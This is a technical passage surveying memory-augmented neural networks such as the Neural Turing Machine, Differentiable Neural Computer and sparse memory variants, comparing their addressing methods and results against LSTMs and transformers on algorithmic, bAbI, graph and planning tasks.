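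- Afzal, Bick and colleagues (2026), in *Raven*, deliberately use no such loss. Their language model also updates only a few slots per token and leaves the rest exactly as they were. They want uneven use, so that a passkey can keep a slot to itself while ordinary text shares the others.

Sparse slots now work at a much larger scale than SAM's. In *Sparse Delta Memory*, Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues (2026) built a slot memory into language models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each token, each head reads 64 slots and writes to 64. In the largest model, a head has 230,400 slots but computes only 960 scores, in two lists of 480. Each slot corresponds to a pair of entries, one from each list, and its score is their sum. The best 64 slots can only combine entries from the best 64 of each list, so the network never has to score all the pairs.

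With matched computation, these models reached a lower training loss than a dense recurrent baseline at every size, and they slightly beat a transformer with full attention at 8 billion parameters. Cabannes and colleagues also train the table's starting contents, so a slot that no training text selects would keep its untrained starting values, as a dying key does.

### Sparse temporal links

Graves and colleagues also proposed a sparse version of the DNC's link matrix. At each step it keeps only the $K$ largest entries of the write weighting and of the precedence weighting, and rescales each set to sum to 1. The step can then create at most $K^2$ new links. After the usual update, it deletes every link with a weight below $1/K$. Each row and column of the matrix sums to at most 1, so at most $K$ links remain in each. With 100,000 slots and $K = 8$, the matrix has at most 800,000 entries instead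 of 10 billion. Memory grows in proportion to $N$, and computation grows as $N \log N$ because finding the largest entries involves sorting.

Graves and colleagues tested this on copying sequences of up to 100 vectors, with 20 runs for each version. They found no systematic difference between $K = 5$ and the full matrix, and values of $K$ from 2 to 20 gave similar results. Copying is a favourable test, since a network that has learned it writes each vector almost entirely to one slot. If a network spreads every write evenly over three slots, each link has a strength of $1/3 \times 1/3 \approx 0.11$, so a threshold of $1/5$ deletes every link.

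Rae and colleagues built a sparse DNC that also avoids the sort. It stores the forward and backward links in two separate matrices with at most eight entries per row, and updates only the few rows each write affects. At 2,048 slots it ran about 440 times faster than the dense DNC and used about 240 times less memory over 10 steps. At larger sizes the dense version exceeded the computer's memory.

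Making the DNC sparse required some compromises. No gradient passes through the links, and the model uses SAM's least-recently-used rule instead of free gates. The forward update also doesn't remove a slot's old outgoing links when the slot is rewritten, so a reused slot can point both to its former successor and to its new one. The sparse DNC still learned the bAbI tasks at least as well as the dense one, but those tasks hardly use the links.

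### Heads that choose a single slot

A discrete head reads or writes one slot, so the amount of computation needn't depend on the size of the table, and a read returns a stored vector instead of a blend. But, like the hard read in the first section, it gives backpropagation no gradient for the address.

The usual substitute is to treat the weighting as a set of probabilities. The head draws a slot at random, and training makes the choice more likely if the outcome was good. The REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates the gradient as

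$$\hat g = (R - b)\,\nabla \log p(a)$$

Here $a$ is the slot drawn, $p(a)$ its probability and $R$ the reward, usually the log-probability that the network gave to the correct answer. The baseline $b$ is a prediction of the reward that doesn't depend on which slot was drawn. On average, $\hat g$ equals the true gradient of the expected reward, but single estimates can be far from it.

In the first section's example, two slots hold 2 and 6, and the head picks them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer is 6, and the reward is minus the squared error. If the rest of the sequence adds −100 to the reward whichever slot the head picks, the reward is −116 for slot 1 and −100 for slot 2. The true gradient for slot 2's score is 3.36, but with no baseline the estimate is 34.8 when the head draws slot 1 and −70 when it draws slot 2. So in the 30% of draws where the head picks the correct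 slot, training pushes that slot's score strongly down. With a baseline equal to the expected reward, −111.2, the two estimates become 1.44 and 7.84. Their average is still 3.36, but their standard deviation falls from 48 to about 3.

A head that can move back, stay or move forward at each step has about 3.5 billion possible paths over 20 steps, and training requires determining which moves contributed to the result.

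### Zaremba and Sutskever's discrete tapes

Zaremba and Sutskever trained a controller that moves over an input tape, a memory tape and an output tape in whole steps. They trained the moves with REINFORCE and what the network writes with backpropagation. To reduce the variance of the REINFORCE gradient estimates, they credited each move only with rewards that came after it, subtracted a baseline at each step, and trained a separate LSTM to predict that baseline. This LSTM reads the entire input first, so it can predict a low reward for an unusually hard example. They found all three measures necessary.

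Two controllers were tested on five tasks with sequences of symbols: copying, removing duplicates from an input that repeats each symbol three times, reversing, repeating the input two or three times, and reversing when the input head can only move forward. An LSTM controller solved only the first two. The second controller solved all five, but it had built-in connections that pass an input symbol straight to the memory or the output. Those connections suit tasks that rearrange symbols and wouldn't help with most others.

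Only the last of the five tasks used the memory tape. In the others, the network could move its head back and forth over the input, so these tasks tested discrete movement more than discrete storage. Sorting, long addition, and repeating an input that could be read only once were too difficult for the network.

The model either learned a task within 20,000 updates or never learned it. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language* (2021) reports the same pattern on strings of balanced brackets. Coding errors were another obstacle. Zaremba and Sutskever's early programs computed wrong gradients, and they discovered this only after writing a checker that runs through every possible sequence of moves on a tiny problem.

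*Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (2015) describes a related system trained with Q-learning, which learns to predict the future reward of each action. It also says that discrete interfaces are harder to train than continuous ones because they rely on reinforcement learning.

### Soft and discrete heads on the same network

Gulcehre and colleagues compared soft and discrete heads on the same modified NTM. The discrete version samples a slot during training and takes the most probable one after training. They trained it using REINFORCE with a running average of the reward as a baseline, a second, input-dependent baseline, and a bonus for keeping the choices varied. The table gives the average error on the 20 bAbI tasks.

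| Controller | Soft heads | Discrete heads | Discrete heads, soft at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, one lookup per step | 29.5% | 27.9% | not tested |
| GRU, three lookups per step | 24.2% | 21.8% | not tested |
| Feedforward | 12.8% | 68.3% | 37.8% |

With a GRU controller, discrete heads did slightly better. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that some tasks need one exact fact, which would be spoiled by blending it with others. On questions about lists and sets, for example, the error with three lookups fell from 11.0% to 0.7%. They report one figure per setting and no spread between seeds, so the average gains of about two points could be due to chance.

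The result is much clearer for a feedforward controller, which has no state of its own to fall back on when the heads choose badly and is therefore fully exposed to noisy gradient estimates. Starting with soft heads and gradually switching to discrete ones nearly halved the error, but it was still about three times the error with soft heads. Gulcehre and colleagues also trained a feedforward network with soft heads and made the heads discrete only for the test. Its error rose from 12.8% to 57.2%, so the network must have relied on blends of several slots and not just on the top one.

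On other tasks, the discrete heads never did better than soft heads. They failed associative recall, which soft heads solved. On handwritten digits presented one pixel at a time in a scrambled order, they reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 93.4% for soft heads. Without the input-dependent baseline, the discrete heads reached 89.6%.

Another way to avoid accessing every slot is to arrange the slots as the leaves of a binary tree, as in *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory* (2016). The network starts at the root and moves left or right at each node, so it can reach any of 1,024 slots in ten steps.

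### Memory commands as tokens

A language model can write memory commands in the text it generates. Sung, Hartmann and Zhou (2026), in *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory*, trained small transformers to write commands that store a value in a named memory entry or read it back. An ordinary program carries out each command and, for a read, inserts the stored value into the text. The address is exact, and the memory is outside the neural network.

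Training them requires no gradient through the address. A conventional algorithm solves each problem and writes out a trace of its steps, including the correct read and write commands. The model then learns to predict the next token of that trace, as in ordinary language-model training. Because the trace provides every address as a target, the model doesn't have to discover by trial and error where to store something.

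The main test was the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. A recursive solution repeats many subproblems, and the memory lets the model look up their answers instead of recomputing them. With ten items, a 25-million-parameter model solved 97% of problems with the memory and 74% without it, and the memory cut the time per problem from 25 seconds to 10. With four to six items, the memory made little difference. On a shortest-path task whose algorithm repeats no subproblems, the extra memory commands roughly tripled the generation time.

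Sung and colleagues also trained a 3-million-parameter model on the same traces with the memory disabled, so it had to predict the stored values itself. With ten items, its accuracy was 64%, compared with 92% when the memory worked, so the gain doesn't come only from shorter traces.

Exact commands can also fail. In the smallest model, with six items, accuracy was 28% when the program carried out every command, including reads of entries that didn't exist. The same model without memory reached 58%. Removing the invalid reads and letting the model compute the answer itself raised accuracy to 68%.

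The method needs an algorithm that can produce correct traces in advance, which Sung and colleagues list as a limitation. They also mention the Unified Memory Agent, a 2026 system that learns to create, read, update and delete memory entries through reinforcement learning. It doesn't need soft addressing either, but like REINFORCE, it depends on rewards for training.

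## Results on algorithmic tasks against LSTM

A memory table is worth the added training difficulty only if it lets a network learn faster or solve tasks that a plain recurrent network can't. Graves and colleagues tested this in 2014 on five tasks with generated data. For each task, they trained an NTM with a feedforward controller, an NTM with an LSTM controller, and a three-layer LSTM without a memory table.

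### The five tasks

- Copy: the input is 1 to 20 random vectors of eight bits.
- Repeat copy: the input is 1 to 10 such vectors and a number of repetitions, also from 1 to 10.
- Associative recall: the input is 2 to 6 items, each made of three six-bit vectors, followed by one of them as the query.
- Dynamic N-grams: the network reads 200 bits and predicts each one before it arrives. The probability of a one depends on the previous five bits, through a table of 32 probabilities that changes with every sequence.
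- Priority sort: the network reads 20 binary vectors, each with a random priority between −1 and 1, and has to output the 16 with the highest priority in order.

In the N-grams task, the network has to estimate the probability of a one after each of the 32 five-bit contexts as it reads. The best prediction after a given context is $(N_1 + \frac{1}{2})/(N_1 + N_0 + 1)$, where $N_1$ and $N_0$ are the numbers of ones and zeros that have followed that context so far. If a one has followed 00010 twice and a zero once, the best prediction is $2.5/4 = 0.625$.

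| Task | LSTM parameters | Error after training | Inputs longer than in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1,352,969 | NTM lower | NTM copies, LSTM fails |
| Repeat copy | 5,312,007 | both zero | NTM handles longer sequences but loses count; LSTM fails |
| Associative recall | 1,344,518 | NTM near zero, LSTM higher | NTM much better |
| Dynamic N-grams | 331,905 | NTM slightly lower | no test |
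| Priority sort | 384,424 | NTM much lower | no test |

### Learning speed and final error

The NTM outperformed the LSTM most clearly on associative recall. It came close to zero error within about 30,000 training sequences, while the LSTM had not reached zero after a million. The NTM learned faster with a feedforward controller than with an LSTM controller.

On copying, both NTMs learned much faster than the LSTM and ended with a lower error. On repeat copy they again learned faster, but the LSTM also reached zero error, which surprised Graves and colleagues. They suggested that this was because the sequences were half as long, so the network had to hold at most 80 bits instead of 160, and because the LSTM was about four times as large as the one used for copying.

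On dynamic N-grams, the NTM had a small but significant advantage over the LSTM but never quite reached the best possible error. The task requires little storage, since the LSTM's 384 cells could easily hold one estimate for each of the 32 contexts. Graves and colleagues traced one of the NTM's mistakes to a failed lookup, in which the network appears to have read the slot for 01111 after the context 01101.

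Both NTMs sorted with much lower error than the LSTM. Sorting was the only task where an NTM had more parameters than the LSTM, with 508,305 in the version that used a feedforward controller.

### Inputs longer than in training

The LSTM copied sequences of up to 20 vectors almost perfectly but failed on slightly longer ones. The part it copied correctly also got shorter as the input got longer. Lack of room can't be the whole explanation, because 30 vectors contain only 240 bits and the LSTM had 768 cells. It had probably learned a separate way of storing each position up to the twentieth, so it had no method for storing the thirtieth.

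The NTM repeats the same steps for every vector, so it made few mistakes on sequences of 30 and 50 vectors. Its larger failures were repeating a vector at length 120 and overwriting its memory once all 128 slots were full.

On repeat copy, Graves and colleagues tested the NTM on sequences twice as long as those in training, and then on twice as many repetitions. It copied the longer sequences almost perfectly. With more repetitions, it still copied fairly accurately but failed to keep track of their number, and emitted the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. They attributed this to the way the network received the count, as a single number scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Scaling turns 10 repetitions into about 1.6 and 20 into about 5.0, so the controller received an input about three times as large as any in training.

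Aleš's repeat-copy network failed on nearly half of the test sequences when only the number of repetitions doubled, but on just 78 of 10,000 when only the length doubled. It also handled sequences where both doubled, so trouble with counting can't fully explain its failures.

On associative recall, the NTM with a feedforward controller was nearly perfect with up to 12 items, twice the training maximum. With 15 items, its average error was still below 1 bit per sequence, compared with 18 bits for guessing.

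### Replication and the fairness of the baseline

Collier and Beel replicated the copy, repeat copy and associative recall experiments with ten runs per network. In the median runs, the LSTM took 4 to 5 times as many training steps as the memory networks on copy and 1.44 times as many as the NTM on repeat copy. It did not solve associative recall in the time allowed. The NTM and the DNC learned almost equally fast. The pattern across tasks matches the original results, but the validation sequences had the same lengths as the training sequences, so the replication confirms only the training speed and the final error.

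In the original experiments, the LSTM baselines had between 5 and 80 times as many parameters as the NTM with an LSTM controller, except on sorting, where they had 1.4 times as many. But they had less room to store data. On the copy task, the LSTM had 768 cells, while the NTM's table held 2,560 numbers.

It is harder to judge whether the LSTMs were tuned as well as the NTMs. Graves and colleagues list a separate learning rate for each network and task, but don't report how many settings they tried or how many runs they made. Collier and Beel trained every network with the same learning rate, 0.001, which may have suited some better than others.

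Both groups measured learning in training examples or steps instead of hours. This doesn't obviously favour the NTM, because on copying the LSTM uses 1.35 million weights at each step, while the NTM with an LSTM controller uses about 68,000 and makes several passes over its small memory table. The NTM's many small operations may still run more slowly on real hardware, and neither group reports training times.

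### Later tests of slot memories

In 2026, Faria and Candido Junior compared an NTM with other networks of similar size on six tasks: parity, tracking a position on a circle, reversing a string, repeating it, arithmetic modulo 5, and binary addition. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of 41 to 120, using ten random seeds for each network on each task. The networks had to write out intermediate steps, and an answer counted as correct only if every symbol was right.

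The best NTM run scored 100% on each of the six tasks. The best LSTM runs scored between 4% and 14%, and the best transformer runs between 21% and 65%. But only 35% of all NTM runs were perfect, although their average accuracy was 97%. The simplified NTM without content lookup was perfect in 55% of runs and averaged 93%, so moving the heads by position is enough for these tasks.

The LSTM scored only 9% on parity because it had to read the whole string first and then write the running parity at each position. Like copying, this required it to recall the input symbol by symbol. An LSTM can learn parity perfectly when it only has to give the final answer, which takes one bit of memory.

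Two earlier studies tested the NTM on other procedures. Deleu and Dureau trained it to recognise balanced strings of parentheses, and it used the position of its read head to count the open ones. They searched more carefully than Graves and colleagues for a good LSTM baseline, training eight sizes from 2 to 500 units and keeping the one that did best on strings of up to about 200 symbols, far longer than the dozen or so in training. That LSTM, which had only 10 units, still recognised balanced strings at twice the training length but did worse beyond that, while the NTM stayed perfect up to about 20 times the training length.

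Deleu and Dureau attribute the NTM's eventual decline to overflow, because the head can't count beyond its 128 slots. But a random balanced string of 240 parentheses typically nests only about 18 levels deep. If the test strings were drawn at random like the training strings, few could have filled the memory, so gradual blurring of the head's position is a likelier cause.

Castellini (2019), in *Learning Numeracy*, trained NTMs to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 8 bits and tested them on numbers of up to 48 bits. The baseline, a three-layer LSTM, had 333,059 parameters. The NTM had 15,011 with a feedforward controller and 63,011 with an LSTM controller.

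On addition, all three networks reached near-zero training error. The feedforward NTM had by far the lowest error on longer numbers, but the NTM with an LSTM controller did slightly worse than the plain LSTM. The weightings may explain these differences. The feedforward NTM stored the first number in consecutive slots. As the second number arrived, it read the matching bit of the first and wrote the results into the slots that followed. The LSTM controller wrote to the table at first and then gradually stopped, apparently relying on its own state instead.

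On multiplication, the plain LSTM had the lowest training error, but its error was very high on numbers only twice as long as those in training. The error of both NTMs grew more slowly with length, but it still grew, so neither had learned a general method.

The DNC does worse on inputs longer than those it was trained on. Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Memory Machines*, trained several networks to read 4 to 16 items and output the four with the lowest priority. With 50 items, the DNC got 55.8% of the output right, close to chance, while their own network reached 72.1%. The DNC had only 26 slots, so it could not have stored all 50 items. It could have solved the task by keeping only the four lowest-priority items seen so far, but it didn't need to learn this in training because its slots could hold all 16 items. Ofner and Kern's standard DNCs also stopped sorting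 reliably at lengths not far beyond those used in training, even though they had slots to spare.

### Networks with a stack or a tape

*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of inputs longer than those seen in training, though it did not use slot memories with content lookup. It covers 20,910 models trained on 15 tasks, with inputs of up to 40 symbols in training and 41 to 500 in testing. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks formal languages by the kind of memory a machine needs to process them. Regular tasks need only a fixed number of states, context-free tasks need a stack, and context-sensitive tasks need a tape on which the machine can reach every cell.

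The table compares an LSTM and a transformer with two memory networks that each have a simple recurrent controller. The Stack-RNN pushes and pops vectors on a soft stack. The Tape-RNN writes to a row of cells, moves one cell at a time, or jumps. The table gives each network's average accuracy on the longer inputs in its best run. Guessing gives 50%, except on the two tasks marked with an asterisk, where it gives 20%.

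| Task | Memory needed | LSTM | Transformer | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | fixed number of states | 100.0 | 52.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse a string | stack | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Arithmetic with brackets* | stack | 59.2 | 32.5 | 96.1 | 95.4 |
| Output a string twice | tape | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| Binary addition | tape | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 100.0 |
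| Binary multiplication | tape | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| Sort a string of five symbols* | tape | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

The type of memory predicts most of these results. A stack returns the last symbol first, so it suits reversing a string but not repeating it. The LSTM's success at sorting is an exception, but it makes sense because five different symbols can be sorted by counting each one, and LSTM cells are good at counting.

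The Tape-RNN resembles an NTM that addresses its table by position alone, but it can also jump by exactly the length of the input, so after writing a string it can return to the beginning in a single move. An NTM has to learn to leave something in the table that it can search for. Delétang and colleagues also tried six times as many settings for the Tape-RNN as for the LSTM, which raises its best score. Even averaged over seeds, the Tape-RNN scored 90.0% on outputting a string twice and 74.3% on binary addition, compared with 56.5% and 54.8% for the LSTM.

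A network with external memory may still fail to generalise, even on a task that suits the memory. When Delétang and colleagues trained the Stack-RNN to reverse strings of fewer than 10 symbols, it failed on longer strings, probably because it had memorised the short ones. Training has to include inputs long enough that memorising them is harder than learning the procedure.

Das and Mali (2024), in *Exploring Learnability in Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks*, also studied stacks instead of slots. They trained networks on strings of 40 to 80 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 400. In some networks, they froze parts at their random starting values. One task was to recognise strings made of a's, then b's, then c's, in equal numbers. On the longest strings, a stack network reached 81% when they trained all of it and 97% when they trained only the memory. They conclude that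 training every part can make a network unstable on long inputs.

The results are less consistent than this suggests. A second type of stack network scored lower on the same task when only its memory was trained, 72% against 85%. The abstract attributes the gains to a frozen memory, but in the results that variant is labelled as having only its memory trained. On strings made of a sequence, a marker and the same sequence again, no network exceeded 50% at the longest lengths. An LSTM with frozen recurrent weights reached 99% on the counting task, so the gains there are weak evidence for the value of an external memory.

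### Which tasks favour a slot memory

The advantage over the LSTM tends to be larger when a network has to hold more arbitrary data. In the replication, the LSTM was far behind on copying up to 20 vectors and only a little behind on repeating up to 10. Regan and colleagues had networks copy 100 vectors of ten random numbers between −1 and 1. Always answering 0 would give an average squared error of about 0.33. Among the recurrent networks, only the DNC and two others with separate memories had errors below 0.05. The DNC had no such advantage on parity, which needs one bit of storage, because nearly all the networks did well.

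Slot memory also has an advantage in indirect lookup, where one stored item leads to another. In associative recall, any item might be the query, so the network can't prepare the answer in advance and has to store every item with its link to the next. The LSTM failed this task in both the original experiments and the replication, even though the task involves less data than the copy task (at most six items of 18 bits each, compared with 20 vectors). The DNC of Regan and colleagues solved a version of it with a loss below 0.001.

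Networks with external memory gain a larger lead over the LSTM when test inputs are longer than training inputs, provided that they have learned steps that don't depend on length and their tables have enough slots. Networks without a table can also generalize to longer inputs. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) cites a transformer that copies strings twenty times longer than its training strings by looking for the previous occurrence of the last few symbols. A transformer keeps its whole input available, so it doesn't need to learn where to write. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes LSTMs and other recurrent networks that issue commands to read and write an external store. On tasks including arithmetic, reasoning and coding, they handled longer inputs much better than transformers did. This supports the view that the plain LSTM's difficulty lies largely in storage,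 since the same kind of network can handle longer inputs when it has an external store.

A slot memory helps less when the hard part of a task is the computation. Multiplying two $n$-bit numbers by the usual method takes about $n^2$ steps, but an NTM performs one read-write cycle per symbol, so it gets only about $4n$ cycles for the whole problem. That may explain why the NTMs of Castellini and the Tape-RNN of Delétang and colleagues both failed to learn multiplication that generalized to longer numbers.

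Combining many stored items is also difficult. Regan and colleagues gave networks 20 noisy examples of a linear function with 12 inputs and asked for the function's value at new points. The DNC's answers fell within the allowed margin 9.6% of the time and the LSTM's 9.7%. Their own network, which lets all its stored vectors exchange information at every step, reached 30.6%.

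## Results on question answering, graphs and planning

Copying, sorting and recall mostly test whether a network can reproduce what it has read. In the main experiments of the DNC paper, Graves and colleagues used problems that also require the network to combine stored facts: the bAbI stories, paths through graphs, and a puzzle with movable blocks.

### The DNC on bAbI

Each network trained on all 20 bAbI tasks at once, with 10,000 questions per task. It read the stories one word at a time, and the input didn't show which task a story came from. The vocabulary had 156 words and three punctuation marks. A dash marked each place where the network had to output a word of an answer. A two-word answer, such as "milk apple", counted as correct only if both words were right.

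Earlier memory networks received each sentence as a single vector. Word-by-word input makes the sequences several times longer, so the DNC has to keep facts for more steps and learn which words belong together.

The best DNC had a mean error of 3.8% and failed two tasks. The best earlier model trained on all tasks together, the end-to-end memory network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, had a mean error of 7.5% and failed six. The DNC failed positional reasoning, with an error of 12.0%, and task 16, on animal colours, with 55.1%. Task 16 accounts for almost three quarters of the DNC's total error, and the other 19 tasks average 1.1%. The memory network had an error of 0.2% on task 16, but it got 75.7% of the path-finding questions wrong, compared with 3.9% for the DNC.

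### The best run and the average run

The 3.8% error came from a single network that Graves and colleagues selected using validation questions. The setting with the lowest average error was different from that network's. Under that setting, 20 DNCs had a mean error of 16.7%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points, and failed 11.2 tasks on average.

These numbers are consistent. If the errors of 20 runs followed a normal distribution with that mean and spread, the lowest would typically be about 2.5%, and roughly one run in nine would beat the memory network's 7.5%. Variation between runs is therefore about enough to explain a best run of 3.8%. Selecting on validation questions is legitimate, but someone who trains one DNC should expect a result near the mean.

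On some tasks the mean error doesn't describe a typical network. In the original results, which Franke and colleagues reprint task by task, the mean error for path finding is 64.6%, with a standard deviation of 37.4 points. Most likely some of the 20 networks learned to find paths and the rest did not. For example, if 6 networks had an error of 4% and the other 14 an error of 91%, the mean would be 65% and the standard deviation 40 points.

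Models can also rank differently by best run than by mean error. *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (2016) presents a network in which every slot has its own small gated recurrent network. Its best run had an error of 7.4%, nearly twice the DNC's, but its mean over five seeds was 9.7%, well below the DNC's 16.7%. The DNC's best run was chosen from four times as many runs.

Rae and colleagues repeated the bAbI comparison with 15 runs per model. They reported means as well as the best runs because they considered best-of-15 comparisons noisy. The table shows their results beside the original means. *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Soft and Hard Addressing Schemes* (2016), another version of the paper by Gulcehre and colleagues, quotes the original NTM mean. The original LSTM mean is less certain, but it probably comes from the same experiments as the DNC's original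 figures, since Liang and colleagues print them together.

| Network | Original mean | Mean, Rae and colleagues | Best run, Rae and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 27.3% ± 0.8 | 28.7% ± 0.5 | 28.0% |
| NTM | 28.5% ± 2.9 | 26.6% ± 3.7 | 17.5% |
| DNC | 16.7% ± 7.6 | 12.8% ± 4.7 | 5.2% |
| Sparse Access Memory (SAM) | not tested | 11.5% ± 5.9 | 4.1% |
| Dense Access Memory (DAM) | not tested | 8.7% ± 6.4 | 3.3% |
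| Sparse DNC | not tested | 6.4% ± 2.5 | 2.9% |

On average, the NTM did no better than an LSTM on bAbI, so a readable and writable table is not enough for this benchmark. DAM reads all its slots softly, as the NTM does, but it writes only to slots it has recently read or to the least used one. Its mean error was a third of the NTM's, which suggests that the NTM's main problem is choosing where to write.

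In both sets of experiments, the DNC's advantage over the LSTM is large compared with the spread between runs, and it is greatest on tasks that need particular facts from a story. In the replication, the LSTM got 30.9% of the single-fact questions wrong and the DNC 2.2%. Both had error rates below 1% on questions about two-argument relations.

### Following paths through graphs

Many bAbI sentences state a relation between two things, so a story is in effect a small graph. Graves and colleagues also gave the network graphs directly. Each input vector described one connection as a triple of start node, end node and connection label. The labels were numbers from 0 to 999, assigned at random for each graph so that the network couldn't memorise them during training. A program made each graph by scattering points in a square and connecting each point to some of its nearest neighbours.

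The network read all the triples in random order and then had to solve one of three problems:

- Traversal: given a start node and a list of connection labels, report every connection along the route.
- Shortest path: given a start node and an end node, output a shortest route between them, after ten steps without input for planning.
- Inference: given a start node and a relation, report the node to which the relation leads. A relation stood for a fixed sequence of two to five connections, as "maternal great uncle" does in a family. The network never saw these sequences and had to work them out from the correct answers during training.

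The best LSTM from an extensive search over settings never finished the first lesson of traversal, the easiest problem, and averaged 37% accuracy after almost two million training examples. The DNC averaged 98.8% on the last lesson after about one million. Traversal, like associative recall, requires the network to store every item it reads.

Graves and colleagues then tested the DNCs, without further training, on a map of the central London Underground with 84 connections and on an invented family tree with 54. The last column of the table shows the error rate per step that would produce each accuracy if errors at different steps were independent.

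| Problem | Test | Accuracy | Implied error per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traversal | random seven-step routes on the Underground | 98.8% | 0.2% |
| Inference | four-step family relations | 81.8% | 5% |
| Shortest path | all four-step shortest routes on the Underground | 55.3% | 14% |

Following given directions takes one lookup per step, and the DNC did it almost perfectly. Finding a shortest path requires a search, and the DNC was right only slightly more than half the time, even with help. The program allowed only moves along connections that left the current station, and during training an optimal planner sometimes made the move instead of the network. A visualisation of one trained DNC suggests that it explored outwards from both the start and the end until the two searches met. The DNC had only ten planning steps, which limited its lookups. Shamshoum and colleagues later argued that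 using a fixed number of planning steps makes DNCs generalise poorly to larger graphs.

### One triple per slot

Graves and colleagues inferred from the write weightings that the traversal network wrote each triple to a separate slot. To check the slots' contents, they trained a logistic regression classifier on 40,000 of the network's write vectors to predict which triple the network was reading when it produced each vector. The classifier then recovered the Underground connections from the slots.

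The same classifier also showed how one read head used content lookups to find each connection on a route. For the final step of a test route that began at Victoria, the classifier decoded this head's key as a triple with a station and a line but no destination. The key retrieved the slot holding the complete triple, whose destination was Tottenham Court Road. Each destination becomes the starting station in the next key, so the network can chain lookups through the map.

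This kind of search depends on partial matches. Suppose a stored triple consists of three orthogonal parts of equal length. A key with the correct station and line then has a cosine similarity of $2/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.82$ to the right slot, and of about 0.41 to a slot that matches only the station or only the line. At a key strength of 10, the right slot gets about 60 times the weight of each half-matching slot, which is a workable margin. The missing destination still lowers the score, a problem that Csordás and Schmidhuber later corrected with masks.

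### The block puzzle

For the planning test, Graves and colleagues built a game on a three-by-three board with up to six numbered blocks. In each move, the player takes the top block from one column and puts it on another. Before it can move any blocks, the network reads up to ten goals, each labelled with a letter and made of up to six constraints, such as "block 6 below block 2". It reads one constraint per step. Then a single letter appears, and the network has to rearrange the blocks to satisfy that goal.

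The network learned by reinforcement learning, without being shown correct moves. It received a reward for each satisfied constraint and small penalties for invalid moves. One DNC chose the moves, and a second predicted the future reward to make the learning signal less noisy. The problems grew harder with each lesson. Graves and colleagues trained 20 DNCs and 20 LSTMs, and only the DNC completed the curriculum.

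Graves and colleagues concluded that the network had written a decision to memory before acting on it. They identified the slots that the read heads used when the goal letter appeared, and examined what those slots had contained right after the network wrote them, up to about 60 steps before the first move. From these contents, a linear classifier predicted the network's first move correctly in 89% of cases, compared with 17% for guessing from how often each move occurs.

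The comparison with move frequencies is a weak control because the slots also hold information about the goal, which itself helps to predict the first move. A stronger control would train the same classifier on the raw constraints and the board. But the best first move depends on how the constraints and block positions combine, which is hard for a linear classifier to work out from raw inputs. The 89% accuracy therefore suggests that the network had already done much of this computation. It shows that the information was in memory, but not that the network used it to choose its move.

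### Generated data, small tables and large searches

A program generated the data for every experiment in the DNC paper, and the network received even the Underground map as numbered triples. A memory of up to 512 slots was enough for these experiments, but Graves and colleagues wrote that real-world data would need thousands or millions. They also chose the settings by large grid searches and needed a curriculum for everything except bAbI. They ran a separate search for the LSTM on the graph tasks, so poor tuning probably does not explain its failure there. But an LSTM can access earlier inputs only through its state, and the graph and puzzle experiments include no model that simply stores its whole input and searches it.

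Two later tests used real rather than synthetic data. In one, Rae and colleagues showed networks images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, then tested whether they could name new examples of the same characters. The training sequences contained at most about 130 different characters, but the networks still did far better than chance on sequences with 500. With 100 characters, SAM made fewer than 0.2 errors per character and the dense models about 0.4.

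Franke and colleagues trained their improved DNC on CNN news articles with an average length of 775 words. The network had to fill in a missing name in a summary sentence. Their DNC got 69.0% right, and 69.8% with the second controller that reads backwards. A deep LSTM got 57.0%, and the best specialised model got 77.9%. They made no adjustments for the task, so the result shows that a slot memory can handle real text. However, in their implementation, the original DNC takes about four times as long per example as an LSTM and uses more than twice the memory. It would have needed 12 days on the news articles, compared with 4 days for the improved version.

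### Keeping the input instead of learning to write

The end-to-end memory network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues avoids the allocation problem by storing every sentence in order and never changing it. Each sentence $i$ becomes two vectors, $m_i$ for matching and $c_i$ for the content to return. The question becomes a vector $u$, and one lookup, or hop, computes

$$p_i = \text{softmax}(u^{\top} m_i), \qquad o = \sum_i p_i\,c_i, \qquad u' = u + o$$

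The model uses the updated query $u'$ for the next hop. Each sentence has its own slot, and a learned vector added to it marks its position, so the model needs no usage vector, free gates or temporal links. Later writes can't damage a stored sentence, and the gradient to it doesn't pass through any erase factors.

Several hops are essential for questions that require several facts. With 1,000 training questions per task, error on questions that require two facts fell from 62.0% with one hop to 15.6% with two and 14.0% with three.

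To test how much having to learn to write to memory hurts performance, Gulcehre and colleagues trained a separate network for each bAbI task. The average error was 31.4% for the NTM, 36.4% for an LSTM and 4.2% for the end-to-end memory network. They attributed the gap between the NTM and the memory network to the difficulty of learning to manipulate and store a complex input.

Storing everything moves the difficulty from writing to reading. When a fact changes, the old and new sentences both stay in memory, and the model has to favor the later one when it reads. A DNC could instead overwrite the old fact.

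Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) found in *Universal Transformers* that being able to read from a full record doesn't guarantee success. A standard transformer trained on all bAbI tasks together had an error of 22.1%, failed 12 tasks and always overfitted. Their Universal Transformer applies one layer repeatedly instead of a stack of different ones and, like the memory network, receives one vector per sentence. Its error was 0.47% with no failed tasks, and 0.29% when the model could vary the number of repetitions for each position. These error rates are also the best of ten runs, so they are comparable to the DNC's best result of 3.8%, not its mean. The average number of repetitions rose from 2.3 for questions that needed one fact to 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three.

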